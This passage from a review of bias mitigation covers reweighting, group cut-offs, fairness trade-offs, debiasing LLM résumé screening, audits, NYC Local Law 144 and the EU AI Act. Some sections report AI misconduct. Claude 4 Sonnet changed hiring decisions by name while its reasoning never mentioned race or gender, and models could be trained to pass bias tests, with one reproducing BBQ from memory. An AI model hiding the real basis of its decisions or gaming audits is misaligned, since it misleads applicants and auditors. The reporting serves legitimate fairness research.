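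Earlier researchers had found that retraining could help even when the new data were as unbalanced as the old. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) investigated why in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*. They kept the amount of data constant and varied the size of the minority groups from 5% to 100% of the majority groups, separately for initial training and retraining. Retraining gave significant gains only when its data were better balanced than the initial training data. The benefit therefore seems to come from the balance of the data rather than from retraining itself.

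Some versions improve the balance without group labels. Automatic feature reweighting weights each example in proportion to exp(−γ · p), where p is the probability that the first model gave the correct label, and adjusts for the size of each class. With γ at 4, an example with a p of 0.1 counts about 25 times as much as one with a p of 0.9. Many of the examples that the first model gets wrong belong to minority groups, so these groups gain influence, but so would mislabelled examples.

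### Removing weak features

Leino and colleagues corrected a different problem, in which a model predicts one label too often because many weak features point towards it. They measured each feature's influence as the average change in the model's output when the feature changes slightly. They kept the features with the strongest positive and negative influence and set the weights of the rest to zero. To decide how many of each to keep, they searched for the numbers that left the fewest excess predictions of that label on the training data without lowering accuracy there.

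This removed nearly all of the excess in the network that labelled faces as attractive, though the paper gives the reduction as 95% in one place and about 98% in another. Accuracy improved most on the prostate data, rising from 52.7% to 90.2% as the excess fell from 47.3 points to 10.0. On a colon dataset, the excess barely fell, from 23.1 points to 22.6.

The method requires only the true share of each label. Because it doesn't require group labels, it offers no guarantee about gaps between groups.

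### Matching the training ratios

The constraint that Zhao and colleagues designed to reduce amplification works on the predictions of a model that is already trained. For each activity, it requires

b − 0.05 ≤ men predicted / (men + women predicted) ≤ b + 0.05

where b is men's share in the training data. Men made up 33% of the cooks in training, so their share of the predicted cooks should be between 28% and 38%.

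The program first makes its usual predictions for a whole batch of images. If it has predicted too few male cooks, it slightly lowers the score of every "woman cooking" prediction relative to "man cooking", predicts again, and repeats this up to 100 times. These adjustments mostly change uncertain cases. An adjustment of 0.3 changes the prediction for an image that scores 2.0 for a woman and 1.8 for a man, but not for one that scores 5.0 and 1.0.

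The correction worked only partly. On the imSitu test images, average amplification fell from 4.2 percentage points to 2.5, and the number of activities outside the permitted range fell from 149 to 102. Men's share of the predicted cooks rose only from 16% to 20%. Accuracy hardly changed, falling from 24.1% to 24.0%.

The method uses the model's own gender predictions, so it can be applied without knowing the true gender of anyone in the new images. But it assumes the new images have the same gender ratios as the training data. If the new images come from a cookery school for men, for example, the constraint will introduce errors.

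### Separate cut-offs for each group

A developer who can't retrain a model, perhaps because a vendor owns it, can still set a different cut-off for each group. The right cut-offs depend on what the developer wants to equalise. The simplest goal is equal selection rates, also called demographic parity. If 50% of men and 30% of women score above 60, the developer can keep the cut-off at 60 for men and lower it for women until 50% of women pass.

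Equal error rates, or equalised odds, take the true outcome into account. The lender must approve the same share of each group among people who would repay a loan, and likewise among people who would default. A weaker version, equal opportunity, applies this requirement only to those who would repay.

Moving one cut-off usually cannot match two rates at once, so Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed making some decisions at random. Suppose a cut-off of 50 approves 90% of a group's good borrowers and 40% of its bad ones, while a cut-off of 70 approves 70% and 10%. If the lender approves everyone above 70 and tosses a coin for those between 50 and 70, it approves 80% of the good borrowers and 25% of the bad ones. These rates may match those from a single cut-off in another group whose scores are less accurate. But the lender is deliberately ignoring differences in score between 50 and 70,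 so equality comes partly from making the decisions for one group worse.

### The objection to separate cut-offs

With separate cut-offs, two people with the same score can get different decisions because one is a man and the other a woman. Many people consider this unfair, and it can be illegal. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 bars employers from using different cut-off scores on employment tests according to race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Firms also need to know each applicant's group to use this method, and they may not be allowed to ask.

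Defenders reply that the same score can reflect different levels of ability, so using one cut-off for everyone can treat equally able people differently. If an automated marker gives language learners 75 points for answers that deserve 80, for example, a pass mark of 80 fails learners who know as much as students who pass.

This reply is convincing when there is evidence that the scores underrate a group. It doesn't work when the scores are equally accurate for everyone, and a firm would have to defend separate cut-offs on other grounds, such as making up for past exclusion. A firm that knows its scores are wrong could also correct them. Reweighing and adversarial training avoid the most direct form of the objection because the finished model can apply the same rule to everyone, but developers still use group membership to choose that rule.

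### Why the criteria conflict

No choice of cut-offs can satisfy every reasonable definition of fairness when base rates differ. Chouldechova showed this in 2017 with an identity that holds for any group:

false-positive rate = p/(1 − p) · (1 − precision)/precision · (1 − miss rate)

Here p is the base rate. Precision is the share of flagged people who have the outcome, the miss rate is the share of people with the outcome whom the model does not flag, and the false-positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom it flags.

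The identity follows from counting. In a group of N people, p · N have the outcome, and the model correctly flags p · N · (1 − miss rate) of them. For each correct flag, it makes (1 − precision)/precision wrong ones. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the (1 − p) · N people without the outcome gives the false-positive rate.

Suppose a model predicts reoffending in two groups of 1,000 people, with a precision of 0.8 and a miss rate of 0.2 in both.

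| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 250 |
| Correctly flagged | 400 | 200 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 50 |
| People who don't reoffend | 500 | 750 |
| False-positive rate | 20% | 6.7% |

A flag is equally reliable in both groups, but someone who won't reoffend is three times as likely to be flagged in the group with the higher base rate. To equalise the false-positive rates, the developer has to let precision or the miss rate differ between the groups, unless their base rates are equal or the model never flags anyone wrongly. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar result for risk scores in 2016.

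This model flags exactly as many people in each group as reoffend, so it does not amplify bias. Its error rates still differ between the groups, much as those of COMPAS did.

Equal selection rates also conflict with equal error rates when the outcome is more common in one group than in the other. If p is the share of a group that has the outcome, the group's selection rate is p · (1 − miss rate) + (1 − p) · false-positive rate. Suppose p is 50% in one group and 25% in the other, and both groups have a miss rate of 20% and a false-positive rate of 20%. The model then flags 50% of the first group and 35% of the second. With equal error rates, these shares could match only if the model flagged people with and without the outcome equally often, which would make it useless for predicting the outcome.

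The conflict between equal error rates and equal precision assumes fixed base rates. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) argues that adjusting the stakes of a decision can resolve it, because people respond to the consequences. With an imperfect classifier, their response would have to make the base rates equal. The argument is theoretical, and a bank or court may have little power to change behaviour in this way. Most institutions therefore have to decide which error matters more. For example, a court might prioritise equal false-positive rates because a person who is wrongly flagged can lose their freedom.

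### Results on tables of personal data

The same conflict appears in *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which compares eight established methods on income, reoffending and credit data. It averages results over four kinds of model and three random splits of the data. One task was to predict who earned more than $50,000. The gaps below are between men and women, in percentage points.

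| Method | Accuracy | Gap in selection rates | Gap in high earners correctly identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 84.9% | 18.1 | 9.6 |
| Weakening the link between gender and label in the data | 84.5% | 13.3 | 2.8 |
| Adversarial training | 84.1% | 4.8 | 21.8 |
| Adjusting predictions to equalise error rates | 82.6% | 10.5 | 3.7 |
| Changing predictions near the cut-off | 77.6% | 3.6 | 15.7 |

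Adversarial training nearly equalised the selection rates but more than doubled the other gap, so a developer who measured only selection rates would consider it a success. The results were different in the reoffending data, where adversarial training widened the gap in selection rates between men and women from 28.4 points to 34.8. Adjusting predictions to equalise error rates instead reduced the gap from 28.4 points to 4.0, but lowered accuracy from 64.6% to 60.9%.

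Narla tested separate cut-offs in eight evaluations, two of which used the same data, and compared each corrected model with the same model without the correction. When the original gap in selection rates was above 20 points, the correction reduced it in 9 of 14 cases. When the gap was below 5 points, the correction made it worse in 3 of 4 cases, so a developer needs to measure the gap before correcting it.

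Most of the failures at large gaps came from poor measurement. The reoffending test set had only seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant, so a few decisions could determine the largest gap. When Narla ignored groups with fewer than 30 people, the correction helped in 13 of the 14 cases. The remaining failure involved a model that had memorised its training data, and Narla had chosen the cut-offs on that same data. This original procedure increased the model's gap from 23.5 points to 36.3, while choosing the cut-offs on separate data reduced it to 0.7.

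A good ratio can also hide bad decisions. In data from Lending Club, an online lender, borrowers in the lowest income quarter defaulted 1.44 times as often as those in the highest. One model amplified this difference, predicting default 2.78 times as often for the lowest quarter. Separate cut-offs brought the ratio to 0.97, but by predicting default for about 40% of borrowers in every income group, up from under 4% of borrowers overall before the correction. The true rate was 20%. Part of the increase occurred because the software also changed the accuracy measure it was maximising.

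### Results on images and text

Researchers usually compare models that rely on misleading cues by their accuracy on the worst group, meaning the one where accuracy is lowest. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) collects results from four standard tests. In the table, "balanced groups" means giving every group equal influence throughout training. "Train twice" means training a model, giving more weight to the examples it got wrong, and training again.

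| Method | Group labels for all training data | Birds | Blond hair | Contradictions | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced groups | Yes | 87.6% | 84.3% | 69.6% | 72.0% |
| Worst-group training | Yes | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 70.0% |
| Train twice | No | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |

Worst-group training did best on three tests, but on toxic comments the simplest method was at least as good. Training twice came within 8 points of the best result on every test. It used no group labels for the training data, although it still used some group labels to choose its settings.

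Worst-group training also generally beat last-layer retraining in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), probably because it can change the whole network. But it took longer, and on one artificial dataset it lowered accuracy for the majority groups. Applying worst-group training to the last layer alone may lose much of the benefit. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) reports a worst-group accuracy of 65.4% on the birds with this approach, far below the published 91.4% for the full method. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the network in the 2026 paper was deliberately trained in a simple way and tested on different images.

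Simple baselines do even better when researchers tune them properly. Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, compared 13 bias-mitigation methods with ordinary training on seven image datasets, tuning each one. The goal was to reduce gaps between groups without lowering accuracy for any group. Most of the methods didn't reliably beat well-tuned ordinary training.

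One method that penalises differences between groups shows why this condition matters. On celebrity photographs, it made the rates at which the model labelled men's and women's hair as wavy much more similar, but accuracy fell from 83.8% to 77.1% in the worse-off group and from 86.6% to 80.3% overall. Philosophers call this "levelling down", and it has no clear benefit for anyone.

Tan and colleagues recommend RandAugment, which applies random changes such as rotation to the training images and needs no group labels. It was the only method whose selected models matched or improved accuracy for both groups on all seven datasets, in both the validation data used to choose settings and the final test data. However, the accuracy gap between groups grew slightly on five of the seven datasets because the better-off group gained more, so the results don't support Tan and colleagues' claim that RandAugment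 consistently brings groups closer together.

Gains often disappeared on new data. Last-layer retraining improved accuracy for both groups on all seven datasets in validation, but on only two in the final test. A vendor's check on its own data may be similarly unreliable. Pymetrics tried to remove bias from every model but still had positions with adverse impact.

The Waterbirds photographs may also make these methods look better than they are. Last-layer retraining raised accuracy in the worse-off group from 84.2% to 89.1% on Waterbirds, but only from 83.76% to 83.78% on the celebrity photographs. Tan and colleagues suspect that a misleading background is easier to correct than the subtler differences between groups of people.

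## Correcting language models and auditing deployed systems

A company that screens applicants with a language model usually can't reweight the training data, because another company trained the model. The easiest option is to change the prompt, for example by adding an instruction to ignore race and gender. The company can also remove names and other cues to these traits from the applications. If it has its own copy of the model, it can train that copy further or edit its activations, the numbers the model computes as it reads a text.

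### Instructions against bias

Instructions against bias work well in simple tests but can fail when the prompt resembles a real hiring task. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked models whether to interview candidates for IT jobs. They used real résumés and changed only the name and pronouns to suggest a Black or white, male or female candidate. They report the difference in interview rates between two versions of the same résumés, which would be zero under equal treatment. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a short reminder that discrimination is illegal to three paragraphs on fairness.

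With simple prompts, the racial gap was at most about 2 percentage points in the four open models. The researchers then added a company name, job locations and a description of the company's culture from Meta's careers page. The gap in Mistral Small 24B grew from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Asking these commercial models to write out their reasoning removed the gaps, but the gaps returned when the researchers also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

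Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men, even though two of the four instructions explicitly warned against favouring disadvantaged groups. Deleting the passages about diversity from Meta's description made little difference. Developers may have overcorrected for the opposite bias during training, but Karvonen and Marks didn't test this.

Reading the models' reasoning wouldn't have revealed the problem. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the name changed, and its reasoning never mentioned race or gender. It accepted a military IT specialist's résumé under the name Tamika Williams because the skills were transferable, but rejected the same résumé under the name Todd Baker, partly for lacking experience at a modern technology company.

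### Removing names and other cues

Removing names from résumés leaves other clues to a candidate's race. Karvonen and Marks added one line to anonymous résumés saying that the candidate belonged to the alumni network of either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly white one (Georgetown or Emory). Models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges, despite instructions against bias.

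The colleges also differ in prestige and academic focus, so race may not be the whole explanation. But the preference largely disappeared when the researchers edited out the models' representation of race, which suggests that race was a major cause. An employer could delete colleges too, but would lose information that may be relevant to the job. Wording can also act as a proxy, as it did in the résumés that models wrote for the Bocconi study.

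### Editing activations

The edit relies on the fact that models often represent an attribute such as race as a direction in their activations. An activation is a long list of numbers, and moving it along this direction makes the text look more like one about a white person or more like one about a Black person. Karvonen and Marks find and neutralise the direction in four steps at every layer of the model:

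1. They run the model on invented scenarios about white and Black people, such as hiring and credit decisions, and average the activations for each group. Call the averages r₁ and r₂.
2. They subtract r₂ from r₁ and divide each number by its standard deviation, so that numbers that always vary widely don't dominate. They then scale the result to a length of 1, which gives the direction u.
3. They calculate the position of each average along this direction, r₁ · u and r₂ · u, and take the midpoint, b. The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results.
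4. When the model reads a résumé, they replace each activation v with v − (v · u − b) · u, which moves it to the midpoint along u and changes nothing else.

They do the same for gender and apply both corrections together.

For example, suppose a layer has only two numbers, each with a standard deviation of 1. The averages are (5, 1) for white people and (1, 4) for Black people. The difference is (4, −3), which has a length of 5, so u is (0.8, −0.6). The averages are at 3.4 and −1.6 along u, and the midpoint is 0.9. If a résumé gives (6, 3) with a typically white name and (2, 6) with a typically Black one, the edit turns both into (4.32, 4.26), so the next layer receives the same input for either name.

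Karvonen and Marks first tried moving activations to zero instead of the midpoint, but this severely damaged the Gemma-3 models. With the midpoint, the gaps in interview rates in realistic prompts were typically below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5. This is encouraging because the directions came from invented scenarios, while the test used real résumés. Nguyen and Tan had earlier used a different method to remove race from two smaller models, which reduced bias by about half but transferred poorly to other prompts.

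The edit had side effects in some models. The table shows scores on the MMLU multiple-choice exam and the share of candidates accepted in the realistic setting.

| Model | Exam before | Exam after | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
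| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance rates mainly to correcting bias, but this can't fully explain the increase for Gemma-3 12B. With equal numbers of Black and white candidates, closing a 12-point gap by moving both groups to a rate in between changes the overall rate by at most 6 points. Gemma's overall rate rose by 13.5 points. The edit must also have made the model more likely to accept candidates in general, so an employer would have to check how many people it now accepts.

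The method also requires access to the model's internals, which customers of commercial models usually don't have. Each direction covers only one contrast, such as Black and white or male and female. A developer worried about age or disability would need new examples and another direction.

### Prompting and training compared

Xu, He and colleagues (2025), in *BiasFreeBench*, compared four prompting methods with four training methods, though not with activation editing. One test consisted of 15,678 BBQ questions that didn't give enough information to answer. The other consisted of five-turn conversations that pushed the model towards a biased reply. The score is the share of answers that don't follow the stereotype. These are averages for the four models that the researchers tested with every method:

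| Method | BBQ | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 58.0% | 68.9% |
| Warn the model about bias | 66.1% | 91.4% |
| Ask it to revise its answer | 75.5% | 86.5% |
| Have it rewrite the prompt first | 88.4% | 76.3% |
| Ask it to reason while avoiding bias | 81.2% | 95.1% |
| Fine-tune on answers that contradict stereotypes | 56.0% | 73.8% |
| Train it to prefer such answers to stereotyped ones | 62.2% | 73.9% |
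| Subtract a "bias vector" from its weights | 82.8% | 74.5% |
| Train it to be both helpful and harmless | 44.2% | 59.5% |

Prompting did better overall. Among the training methods, only the bias vector came close to it on BBQ. To calculate the vector, the researchers fine-tune a copy of the model to give biased answers and record how much each weight changes. They then subtract these changes from the original model's weights.

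This made the models much less capable. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on COPA, a two-option test of cause and effect where guessing would score 50%, fell from 94% to 60%. Its accuracy on yes-or-no reading questions fell by 23 points. The other three training methods changed accuracy on these two tests by at most 3 points in any model.

Xu and colleagues didn't run these ability tests with the prompting methods, so the comparison doesn't show that prompting is harmless. On BBQ, rewriting prompts took Llama far more tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) than a warning did, 6.9 million compared with 1.2 million. Rewriting a long conversation also sometimes changed the meaning of the question.

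The comparison also favours prompting because the prompts told the model to avoid bias in the question it was answering, while three of the training methods used sentences from another dataset. For example, after "The physicist was getting ready to go to work", the preferred continuation described a young woman. This teaches a model to replace a stereotype with its opposite, not to recognise that a question has no answer. Self-Debias, which included BBQ questions in its training, did much better on BBQ. The results therefore show that training on unrelated examples transferred poorly to these tests, but they do not show that training is generally weaker. Preference training on gender examples alone worked about as well as training on all kinds of bias, so it did transfer between kinds.

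### Gains from declining to answer

Some of these methods may make a model refuse to answer instead of making it less biased. A model that answered "cannot be determined" to everything would score 100% on BBQ in this benchmark, because Xu and colleagues left out all the questions that had an answer. GPT-4o mini's answers show how much this matters:

| Method | Stereotyped | Opposite of the stereotype | Declined to choose |
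|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 53.1% | 27.2% | 19.6% |
| Reasoning | 7.5% | 4.1% | 88.4% |
| Revision | 20.8% | 35.7% | 43.5% |

Reasoning improved the score entirely by making the model decline more often. When it did choose a group, it chose the stereotyped one 65% of the time, compared with 66% before. Revision overcorrected, so that most of the model's choices now contradicted the stereotype. The benchmark counts these choices as free of bias, although the question supports them no better than the stereotyped ones. Xu and colleagues also tried a score that gives half as much credit for declining, and prompting still did better than training on average.

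Declining is the correct response to these questions, so the gains are real. The objection is more serious for questions that have an answer, although the revision request Luo and colleagues tested reduced accuracy on them only slightly. A hiring model also can't avoid bias by declining to choose, because it has to accept or reject each candidate. This may be one reason instructions that work on benchmarks failed in Karvonen and Marks's realistic prompts.

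### What an audit needs

Since bias can appear when a company adds a paragraph to the prompt, an auditor has to test the whole system as the company uses it. Paired prompts should include the real job description, company information and selection rule. They also need enough résumés. Karvonen and Marks check for chance with McNemar's test, which uses only the résumés whose outcome changes with the name:

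χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

Here b is the number of résumés that pass only with the white name, and c is the number that pass only with the Black name. A χ² above 3.84 counts as significant. Suppose an auditor tests 111 résumés, of which 3 pass only with the white name and 12 only with the Black name. The gap is 8.1 points and χ² is 5.4, so the auditor would detect it. If the counts were 1 and 5, the gap would be 3.6 points but χ² would be only 2.7. With ten times as many résumés and the same proportions, χ² would be 27. A small audit can therefore miss a gap that affects many applicants.

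Paired prompts also miss bias that works through the rest of the résumé. If a model penalises career breaks, it rejects both Ben and Julia when their otherwise identical résumés include one, and the audit finds no gap. Auditors therefore also need the selection rates of real applicants. They need these rates for each position separately, because pooling the data hid the failures at some pymetrics positions. To interpret a gap in these rates, they also need evidence about how well the people selected do the job.

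Companies should repeat the tests whenever they change the model, the prompt or the cut-off. An audit of the software alone can't show how it affects the people who use it. Because people tend to follow a biased system, an auditor would also have to compare recruiters' decisions with and without its recommendations.

### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires much less than this. It bans employers from using an automated tool to screen candidates unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the audit must report selection or scoring rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. Employers must publish a summary and tell candidates who live in the city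 about the tool at least 10 business days before using it.

The law leaves several gaps:

- It doesn't require employers to do anything about a bad result, although other laws against discrimination still apply.
- An audit can combine data from several employers, even if they hired for different kinds of job.
- Auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. With 10,000 applicants, that could exclude a group of 199 people.
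- Auditors may not infer missing information about race or sex. If there is too little real data they can use test data, for which the city sets no standards.
- The employer is responsible for the audit, not the vendor that built the tool.

The required calculations also omit age, so an audit that met only the minimum wouldn't detect the bias against older applicants that Bone and colleagues found. A yearly audit can be out of date within weeks if the vendor replaces the model.

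Enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law, Local Law 144, has been weak. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", citing problems with complaint handling and inaccurate compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's team reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, whereas the city had found one.

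### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act covers both automation bias and feedback loops, but these rules don't apply yet because an amendment that took effect in July 2026 delayed the requirements for high-risk systems. The requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems listed in Annex III, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The National Law Review notes that these include systems for employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, which would otherwise have had to comply from August 2026. For AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, the requirements will apply from 2 August 2028.

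The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on the system's output, and to disregard, override or reverse that output. These powers are useful, but a recruiter who knows about automation bias and can override the system may still follow its recommendation. The article doesn't require anyone to measure how often people correct the system's mistakes.

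The European Commission's *Article 15* covers high-risk systems that "continue to learn" after release. Developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and address any remaining feedback loops. This clearly applies to policing software that updates itself with new patrol records, but less clearly to a vendor that sells a fixed model and trains the next version on that model's decisions, although the loop is similar. The hiring game is also a difficult case because the models developed biases from results in the prompt, without any change to their weights.

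The amendment also added Article 4a, which makes it easier to find such biases. Providers of high-risk systems may process sensitive data, such as race or health, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't be enough. They must also restrict access to the sensitive data and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended. Companies that deploy these systems, and providers and deployers of other AI systems, may do the same for biases likely to cause serious harms such as unlawful discrimination. This part of the article doesn't oblige them to look for bias.

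### A registry, standards and liability

Marin-Llobet and colleagues want governments to go further. They propose a public registry in which independent auditors record each model's biases, using a shared set of tests with numbered versions. The tests would cover hidden as well as openly stated biases, in areas from university admissions to medicine. To make the results matter, they propose four measures modelled on other industries:

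- Minimum standards would tighten over time, as they do for the energy use of refrigerators, and no new model could be more biased than the current standard allows.
- Regulators could bar a highly biased model from high-stakes uses, much as they restrict some drugs with side effects.
- Developers would pay a tax that rises with a model's bias and its sales or use, like the American tax on cars with poor fuel economy.
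- Developers and users would share liability for bias, and a developer that failed to disclose a risk would bear more of it.

They also want auditors to have access to versions of a model from each stage of training, and developers to keep old models available. This would help settle whether bias grows between generations. Most outside studies compare finished models, so they can't show which stage of training caused a change, except in open models such as OLMo.

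One objection to a registry is its cost, most of which would come from designing valid tests, finding human baselines and keeping up with new model versions. Running the tests would cost much less. Testing 20 biases in 10 fields, with 1,000 pairs of prompts for each bias in each field, would require 400,000 answers per model. At 1,000 tokens per answer and $5 per million tokens, that would cost $2,000. Standards and deployment limits could also keep useful models off the market. Marin-Llobet and colleagues acknowledge that overregulation could hamper progress.

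A harder problem is deciding what to measure. Fuel economy is a single number with an agreed meaning, but a model's bias depends on the baseline, the group and the task. If a new model halves the gap between men and women but doubles the gap between younger and older applicants, regulators would have to decide how much each gap matters before they could judge whether the model meets a standard. They would also have to decide whether a preference for Black candidates counts the same as an equally large preference for white ones. Regulators could publish each result separately without making these decisions, but they couldn't set a tax that way, because a tax has to be calculated from a total.

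Developers could also train their models to pass the tests. Pearman and colleagues found one model reproducing BBQ text from memory. Auditors could keep some questions secret and replace them regularly, although new questions make it harder to compare models over time. Even if a model wasn't trained to pass the tests, its results might not predict how it behaves in a particular company, since the same model can seem fair with one prompt and biased with another. A registry would therefore have to supplement employers' audits rather than replace them.

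That dependence on the prompt is a good argument for shared liability. Neither the developer nor the employer can prevent bias alone, because the developer controls the model and the employer decides how to use it. Yet Local Law 144 makes only the employer responsible for the audit. But if a developer's liability depends on whether it disclosed known biases, the developer has a reason not to look for them. Lawmakers could avoid this by requiring developers to test their models for bias or by giving independent auditors enough access to run the tests.
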